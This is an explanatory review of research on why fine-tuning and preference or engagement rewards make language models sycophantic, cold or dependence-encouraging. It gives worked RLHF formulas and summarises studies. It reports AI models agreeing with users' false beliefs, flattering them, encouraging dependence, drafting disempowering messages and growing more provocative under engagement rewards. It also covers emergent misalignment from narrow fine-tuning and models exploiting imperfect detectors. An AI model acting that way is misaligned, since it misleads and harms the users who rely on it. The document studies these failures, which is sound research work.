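The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and their models were small, while Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were all much larger. Fine-tuning therefore had more opportunity to do general damage in Shi and colleagues' study. Their sycophancy test also left little room for a model to get worse, because all three models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time.

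Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth does some harm. They had GPT-4o answer the same 4,803 prompts twice, once warmly throughout and once in a tone that depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where a user sought agreement, and warm for emotional support. The researchers then tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The uniformly warm versions were less honest in all three cases, scoring 27%, 22% and 55%, against 42%, 51% and 62% for the versions with varied tones.

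Fine-tuning can make a small model less accurate even when its tone doesn't change, and making every reply warm also seems to reduce honesty. In the larger models, comparison with the cold controls suggests that the extra errors came from warmth or from something else the rewriting introduced with it.

Neutral training had an emotional drawback of its own. A judge model scored answers to mental-health questions, and the original models scored between about 3.5 and 4. Fine-tuning on the original ChatGPT replies lowered all three models' scores by 0.22 to 0.91, while fine-tuning on warm replies raised them by 0.05 to 0.94. A developer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary assistant conversations could therefore make it colder without meaning to.

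### How examples can shift a whole character

Training a model on warm examples can make it less accurate, even when the examples themselves are accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this happens because warm language in human writing often goes together with a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns the warmth also picks up the reluctance.

A toy calculation shows how this might happen. Treat the model as a mixture of characters,

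$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c w_c \, p(y \mid x, c)$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of character $c$. Suppose that a frank expert has a weight of 0.9 and an agreeable friend has 0.1. The expert writes warmly 10% of the time, and the friend 80%. If training updated the weights by Bayes' rule, one warm example would raise the friend's weight to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

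and a second would raise it to about 0.88. Now suppose that the expert endorses a user's false belief 5% of the time and the friend does so 40% of the time. The model's overall rate would rise from 8.5% to about 36%, although neither example contained a false statement. Real fine-tuning adjusts parameters by small steps and doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so the numbers only illustrate the idea.

Emergent misalignment is a more extreme shift of this kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven misalignment that results from narrow fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which training on insecure code or bad advice led models to express disturbing views and make illegal recommendations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 70B on risky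 financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

A developer could therefore change how a model treats a distressed person without training it on any conversations about feelings. But emergent misalignment usually results from training on bad examples, whereas warmth fine-tuning uses harmless ones and has milder effects, so the comparison does not imply that training on friendly replies makes a model malicious.

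The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model was like before. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. This fits the idea that new examples mostly strengthen characters the model could already imitate.

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, give developers a way to look for such shifts before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. The usual way to find such a direction is to compare average activations,

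$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average over replies that show the trait or lack it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract the vector from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language.

A developer can screen a training example by running it through the model and measuring how far the model's activations point along $v$. If the example scores much higher than the reply the model would have written itself, training on it is likely to push the model towards that trait, so the developer can remove or rewrite the example. The developer can also add $v$ to the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the examples without shifting its own character in that direction.

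But each vector covers only one trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites findings that agreement and flattery have separate directions, so a screen for flattery could miss a reply that agrees with a false belief without flattering the user. Steering a model along one direction also may not correct its whole character. When researchers steered the misaligned Llama 70B towards honesty, its honesty score rose above the original model's, but more than 20% of its answers were still misaligned.

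For emotional harm, a developer would also want vectors for dismissing feelings and encouraging dependence, and would have to check them against human-labelled replies.

### Companion models and their prompts

A companion product can get its character from fine-tuning or from a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Users see only the combined result. In interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked a woman to reassure him of her love. When another participant's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. This reply resembles the dependence-encouraging one imagined for the nursing student, but the interviews can't show whether training or a prompt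 produced it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested warmth without fine-tuning, by giving the original Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o a system prompt with the same warmth instructions. Performance again fell in some conditions, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when users stated false beliefs. A prompt can therefore cause some of the harm without changing the model's parameters.

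Prompts can also make a model colder. *FIGS* (2026) compares eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. Under the ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. For seven of them, the rate of failure to validate a user's feelings appropriately was no more than 5.5% of the relevant conversations. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but validation failures rose significantly in seven, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four models, failures still rose in two when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

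Benchmarks of companion behaviour mostly test finished models, which makes it harder to identify causes. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 test messages based on Reddit posts about AI companions to four general-purpose models: Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. They had not fine-tuned any of these models as companions. Another model then rated each reply for traits classed as reinforcing companionship, such as flattery, human-like claims and attempts to keep the user talking, and for traits classed as maintaining boundaries, such as suggesting human support.

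Companionship-reinforcing traits were more common in all four models, most of all in Gemma. So a model doesn't need companion fine-tuning to reply this way. The most worrying trait, presenting the AI as better than other people, was the rarest.

Kaffee and colleagues say that these behaviours emerge naturally from instruction tuning, but they tested no base models, so they can't tell how much of the behaviour existed before tuning. They also warn that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable. Their warning fits Claude better than o3-mini, which was more likely to set boundaries with vulnerable users.

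The ratings are open to question. A follow-up question can count as an attempt to retain the user, although good listeners ask such questions too. The benchmark also used a single judge and one reply per message, as *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) notes when explaining why it used three judges.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including three tuned for role-play, and gave them all the same system prompt. Each model held a 20-turn conversation with each of 500 simulated users, and judge models rated its emotional support from 1 to 10. In English, the role-play models came 24th, 26th and 28th, with scores of 6.99, 6.56 and 4.28. General models from the same two makers both scored 7.38.

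The models all received the same prompt, so the differences come from the models themselves, but they may differ in much more than role-play training. GPT-4o, a general model, came 27th, below two of the role-play models. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence that role-play tuning makes support worse. It also has no human baseline, so it cannot show how the models compare with a friend or counsellor.

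Liu and colleagues found that the most common kind of failure across the 28 models in the benchmark was offering warm words in place of real support. In one example, a simulated user is about to get married and fears losing control of her life. The warmest-sounding of three replies calls her "sweetheart", tells her the fear is normal and predicts a happy marriage, and it's the one that makes her stop confiding.

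### Can examples teach warmth and candour together?

The loss function does not require a warm model to be agreeable. In the toy calculation, the weight on the agreeable friend rose because nothing in the examples counted against that character. A friend who gently tells people when they are wrong could have written the same warm replies. Examples of warm disagreement would favour that friend over the agreeable one. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on such examples, perhaps taken from skilled therapists, but leave open whether it would work.

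Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, showed that the choice of warm examples matters. They fine-tuned four small models on EmpatheticDialogues, the dataset that had made Rashkin and colleagues' models kinder, and three of the four became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Qwen 7B's compliance rate rose from 40% to 75%.

Cheung and Yang then had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the replies were warm and calming. Training on these conversations improved all four models' results on two safety tests and made their replies warmer. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, most of the safety benefit remained, but the replies did not become warmer.

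The safer replies were not necessarily candid. When a user asked how to torture someone, a model with ordinary warmth training listed methods and promised to be there "every step of the way". The model trained on the new conversations said it wasn't sure what the user meant and would be happy to help if they explained. It gave no harmful information, but it did not refuse. Cheung and Yang did not test whether their models corrected false beliefs, which is the main point of the objection.

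Shi and colleagues' experiment with varied tones comes closer to testing that, since some of its examples showed firm replies to users who wanted agreement. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose but stayed below 10%, going from 3.7% to 9.6% for Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 4.3% to 5.6% for DeepSeek. Counselling scores barely changed for Llama and DeepSeek, and fell for Qwen.

These results support a limited version of the objection. Better examples can reduce the downsides of warmth, but researchers have not yet shown that they can eliminate them. In CompanionBench, challenging a user with care was among the weakest skills of even the best models, which suggests that combining the two is difficult even for large developers with more elaborate training.

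Part of the difficulty comes from the training examples. Shi and colleagues gave each source dataset a single tone, so they trained their models on warm replies to people in distress and firm replies to people seeking agreement. The nursing student who believes that her examiner failed her out of spite is in distress and also seeking agreement. She needs a reply that comforts her about the exam and questions her belief about the examiner, but training data that keeps warm and firm replies separate may not include any that do both.

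## Why do human ratings favour replies that please?

In preference tuning, a rater might choose between a reply that comforts the nursing student but questions her belief about the examiner and one that simply takes her side. What the model learns depends on which reply raters tend to choose and how strongly training pushes the model towards their choices.

### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model gives each reply $y$ to a message $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually relate these numbers to raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

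$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply that scores one point more than its rival wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points more wins 88%. Developers fit the reward model to raters' choices by maximum likelihood, so if raters pick the agreeing reply over its rival 73% of the time, the model learns to score agreement about one point higher, whatever the raters' reasons.

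Developers then tune the dialogue model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the tuned model's probabilities for each reply and $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's. Researchers often call $\pi_0$ the base policy, although the starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of optimisation, since a larger $\beta$ makes it cheaper to move away from the starting model. The exact solution is

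$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's replies and makes the probabilities add up to 1. So tuning, in this idealised form, invents no new replies. It reweights the ones that the model could already give, in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$. DPO aims at the same distribution.

### How tuning amplifies a preference

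Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when tuning makes a trait more common. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. After tuning, the average of $g$ is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

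In the last expression, $p$ is the share of the starting model's replies that have the trait, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over those replies, and $m_0$ is its average over the rest. The trait becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose that agreeing with the student's theory about her examiner earns a reward of 1, questioning it earns 0, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is 2.72 and $m_0$ is 1, so $Z$ is 1.52. The agreement rate rises by $0.21 \times 1.72 / 1.52$, or about 24 percentage points, to 54%. The table also includes a model that starts by agreeing 2% of the time.

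| Agreement before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% |

The rows differ because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. A model that reliably questions one-sided stories before preference tuning is therefore partly protected against a biased reward, though less so as optimisation gets stronger.

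When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the reward gap, here the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, rare replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose one in twenty correcting replies is so well put that it earns 3, while the others still earn 0. Correcting replies then earn 0.15 on average, well below the 1 for agreement. At $\beta = 1$ the agreement rate rises from 30% to 37%, but at $\beta = 2$ it falls to 13%, because most replies are now excellent corrections. Likewise, a few agreeing replies with exceptional rewards can raise the agreement rate even when correcting replies earn more on average.

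Preference tuning can only promote replies that the starting model already gives sometimes. The student needs a reply that is both warm and candid. If the model sometimes produces one, and raters like it much more than plain agreement, strong optimisation will make such replies common.

### Which comparisons create the bias

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap back to the raters. Comparing two agreeing replies can show which is better written, but it reveals nothing about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing reply $y_1$ and one correcting reply $y_0$, can do that. For the Bradley–Terry model, their bias statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins such a pair:

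$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

The reward gap equals $B(x)$ if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited. When the choices fit the model badly, a positive $B(x)$ guarantees a positive gap only if $B(x)$ is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

$B(x)$ can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing reply in most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model will score agreement slightly lower on average. Raters who usually prefer agreement but firmly reject its worst forms can therefore produce a reward that discourages agreement on average.

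Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to the truth. A rater may like a reply because it sounds supportive or saves the user's face, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture, but did not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, and that using independent raters would produce less sycophantic models.

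### Testing the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward gaps occur. In each prompt, a user either asked a factual question and added a wrong guess, or challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 replies supporting the user's position and 64 correcting it. Public reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters then scored all 128 replies.

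The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40% they scored the average reply that agreed with the user's error above the average reply that corrected it. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer. The share was similar for all the reward models.

The researchers next tested whether the gap predicted how behaviour would change. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing N has an effect similar to increasing $\beta$. In the worked example, where any agreeing reply outscores any correcting one, a model that agrees 30% of the time would return an agreeing reply 76% of the time with N = 4, because it would return a correction only if all four replies were corrections.

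In the experiment, agreement rose with N on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one, as the theory predicts. This added to the first test because a different model wrote the replies, although the same reward model scored them. A public version of the second model, already trained with reinforcement learning, also agreed with users more than the version before it. However, Shapira and colleagues did not train that version themselves, so its behaviour is weaker evidence about the gaps they had measured.

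The evidence has other weaknesses. The instruction to agree may have made replies sound more encouraging or confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may partly have been scoring style. Some prompts were also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing would harm nobody. The reward models were small, and none of the questions came from a person in distress. The covariance formula holds for any trait, including coldness and a tendency to encourage dependence, but these experiments measured the gap only for agreement on factual questions.

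### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

If agreement earns too much, one remedy is to subtract something from its reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the tuned model that is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary tuning would produce, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They proved that exactly one model meets this description. It results from ordinary tuning with a penalty of

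$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

on every reply that agrees with a false belief. In the worked example $\lambda$ is 1 at any strength of optimisation. Subtracting it leaves both kinds of reply with a reward of 0, and the agreement rate goes back to 30%. Where ordinary tuning would reduce agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derived a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. Both are optimal in theory, but they did not train a model with either version. They left it to future work to measure whether the penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference tuning than cruder corrections do.

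Using it would require software that detects agreement, which is difficult because users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that a model tuned against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. In emotional conversations, a detector might mistake "Of course you're dreading that call" for endorsement and penalise comfort along with flattery.

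The penalty also applies only where the user is wrong. That is easy to establish for a question about muscle and fat, but nobody outside the dispute knows whether the student's examiner acted out of spite. Even where it applies, the penalty only returns a model to its starting rate of sycophancy, so whatever it learned from pretraining or fine-tuning remains.

### How strongly do raters prefer agreement?

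Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in data that Anthropic had collected to make its models helpful. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. A statistical model then used these features to predict which reply raters preferred, and was right for 71.3% of new pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was about as accurate, so the features captured much of what the reward model had learned.

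Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply a rater chose, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

Optimisation can magnify even a six-point advantage for agreeing replies. If they win 56% of mixed pairs, the Bradley–Terry gap is about 0.24. A starting agreement rate of 30% would then rise to 35% at $\beta = 1$ and to 59% at $\beta = 5$.

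Sharma and colleagues also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Much of that margin probably came from the quality of the writing, because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were not the people who held the beliefs.

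Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. As reinforcement learning progressed, the model more often adjusted its feedback on writing to match the user's opinion of it, and more often repeated users' mistakes. But best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. These mixed results, from 2023 models, would be expected if the reward model scores the pleasing reply higher for some prompts and lower for others.

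*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that raters generally like flattery. The Meta researchers used an automated grader to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three collections of human comparisons: the same Anthropic data; data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between replies from different models; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

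The gap in the table below is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. The last column covers only claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged invalid.

| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
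| Anthropic's data | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and it is often largest where the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But in the last column, which is the closest to social sycophancy, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by a wide margin, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. Community Alignment's raters also marked down replies that endorsed users' unsupported beliefs about themselves, by 7.7 points. Who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge seem to matter at least as much as any general human preference for agreement.

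A weak and mostly justified preference for agreement can still cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. Researchers disagree about how much this contributes to sycophancy in practice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests models at successive stages of training and finds that preference tuning often has little or no effect on sycophancy.

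A model that follows a written rubric can also favour replies that please, although Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human raters with one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead an automated judge to favour sycophantic replies, and their list included empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. The rubrics that emphasised them led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a developer whose rubric rewards empathy should specify how it differs from taking the user's side.

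### When the rater is the person seeking advice

Crowd-workers who rate a stranger's conversation have no stake in it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who had more reason to enjoy agreement because they received the replies themselves. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, is the version published in *Science* of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon research that compared 11 models with Reddit users. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

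A preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments in detail. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged that the narrator was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed the narrator's conduct or agreed with the Reddit users, and answered as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

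| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Repairing the conflict could mean apologising, putting the situation right or changing one's own behaviour. In both experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They rated the quality of its replies only about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, but they did so in both experiments, and a consistent preference of that kind is enough to produce a positive reward gap. The ratings would then reward replies that made people less inclined to apologise.

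Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how many people went on to apologise. It's also harder to call the effect harmful in the second experiment, because the researchers chose types of conflict in which people are often at fault but couldn't know whether a particular participant owed anyone an apology. In the imagined disputes, it's clearer whether someone owed an apology, but the situations are less like real life.

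*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted mainly at Anthropic, used software to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude by their potential for disempowerment. A conversation had this potential if it might distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe form, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were highest in personal areas such as relationships. Disempowerment is broader than emotional harm, but it overlaps with dependence and social sycophancy.

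In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted on the model's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways they seemed to regret. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because these users didn't know they had been misled.

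The ratings are low partly because regret was one of the signs the software looked for. They also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply. Still, the contrast suggests that timing matters. A person asked to rate the draft before sending it might have given it a thumbs-up.

The same study tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The team wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies changed the share of disempowering ones little, which means that, in terms of the covariance formula, the trait had little connection with the reward. Users apparently liked such replies, whereas this reward model did not favour them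 but did not discourage them either. The grader that labelled the replies was noisy, and the team warns that the true effect may be smaller than measured.

### What a rater can see in one reply

Almost any rater will mark down an insult, because it is visible in the text. Tuning according to the formula then helps the user by making insults rarer. If 1% of a model's replies were insulting and scored three points lower than the rest, tuning at $\beta = 1$ would reduce them to about one in 2,000.

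Raters can also see coldness, but only if they notice the feeling in the user's message and think it needed an answer. Rashkin and colleagues' crowd-workers could tell which replies were cold when the researchers asked them how well a reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. A rater asked only which reply is more helpful might reasonably choose the one that gives the resit dates.

Sycophancy depends more on what the rater knows. The crowd-workers in the misconception test had no way to look up the answer, and a rater who reads about a family quarrel has only one person's account of it. Raters may also fail to notice what a reply leaves out. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, an omission that is easy to miss when a reader is enjoying a sympathetic answer.

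A rater can catch a sentence that openly encourages dependence, such as a promise that the student need never tell anyone else, if the instructions say to look for it. But much dependence builds up through replies that contain no such sentence. The disempowerment study describes users who asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, sent its wording almost unchanged, and returned for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. A rater comparing two versions of one of those drafts wouldn't know that the user had stopped writing their own messages. Both versions would look like ordinary help, and the rater would pick the better-written one.

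## What happens when users' own reactions become the reward?

Instead of paying raters, developers can reward a model for users' thumbs-up clicks or for engagement signals such as further messages, session length and return visits. These signals cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the person the reply affects. But they are ambiguous, since a user might write back either because a reply helped or because it hurt.

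Feedback from users also lets a model learn to treat people differently, because a user's messages reveal a good deal about the person who will rate the reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so training can only teach it what works on annotators in general.

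### Longer conversations and return visits

Developers were optimising chatbots for engagement long before ChatGPT. Microsoft released the companion chatbot XiaoIce in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and Gao (2018) described how its designers optimised it for long-term engagement, measured by the expected number of conversation turns per session. They reported that XiaoIce averaged 23 turns, more than other chatbots and even human conversations. The designers wanted it to meet people's need for affection and belonging, and they built in a module for recognising feelings. But the number of turns doesn't show whether a user enjoyed the conversation or felt unable to leave.

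Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors and fictional characters, trained a reward model on this kind of behaviour. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because standard conversation data had made its replies bland. They then labelled its replies automatically. In the simplest scheme, the label for reply $i$ was

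$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user sent at least } K \text{ more messages} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A small reward model learned to predict these labels. The app used it for best-of-N selection, usually among four candidate replies, so the dialogue model's parameters did not change.

Under this scheme, the last reply of every conversation counts as a failure. If the nursing student says goodnight and the model tells her to sleep well, the reply gets a 0 because she goes to bed. A reply that kept her up for one more message would get a 1.

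The researchers also tried a second label, which counted a reply as good unless the user pressed a button to get another version. They tested each label, and the two combined, on separate groups of new users over 30 days. The table compares each group with users of the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
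| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real. Session length was therefore an unreliable guide even to Chai's commercial goal. Return visits may reflect satisfaction better, but dependent users also come back. Irvine and colleagues reported only engagement measures.

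Explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have mattered more than aiming for the top rating. Factors unrelated to the text also affect engagement measures. For example, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

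### Replies that provoke an answer

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined how a chatbot's replies change when users' reactions become the reward. They used public conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot from August 2022 to January 2023, with 3.1 million messages each from the chatbot and its users.

The team defined several signs that a reply had gone well, all based on the user's next message. The simplest was that the user answered at all. Others required an answer of at least 5 or 20 words, or an answer of at least 5 words whose tone was positive, joyful or not negative. For each sign, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a reply would get that reaction. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest.

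Crowd-workers, told that a good reply is sensible, engaging and friendly, compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The second column below gives the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified replies by whether they were controversial or unfriendly.

| How the reply was chosen | Raters' margin | Controversial | Unfriendly |
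|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's ordinary reply | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User likely to answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Answer not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive answer, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful answer, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

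Choosing replies likely to get an answer from a pool of 20 candidates made BlenderBot more controversial and unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke people into writing back. Choosing the candidate BlenderBot was most likely to generate had no such effect, so the increase probably came from selecting for answers rather than from picking among many candidates. Questions also invite answers, and the share of replies seeking information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%.

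This experiment measured unfriendly or confrontational replies rather than sycophancy. Such replies are close to distressing ones, and they became more common even though no one had labelled hostility as good.

The effects are uncertain because each percentage comes from only 200 replies. The rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% amounts to seven replies and could easily be chance. The rise in controversial replies, from 34 to 49, is more convincing, and so is the fall to 17 with the joy signal. GPT-3.5's judgements matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time, but that is less reassuring when the fault is rare. If 9% of replies were unfriendly, a judge that never called anything unfriendly would still be right about 91% of the time.

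Raters preferred the replies chosen to draw long answers over BlenderBot's ordinary ones by 12 points, even though the chosen replies were more often unfriendly. They may not have been rewarding the unfriendliness, since the margin grew to about 16 points when the researchers left out replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. So the model improved on most messages but got worse on a few, which an average preference score doesn't show.

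The abstract describes the harmful signals as "optimizing for conversation length", but all the signals in the table concern only the user's next message. The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages or words a user would write in the rest of the conversation, but they dropped these signals because the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test what happens when a developer rewards the length of the whole conversation.

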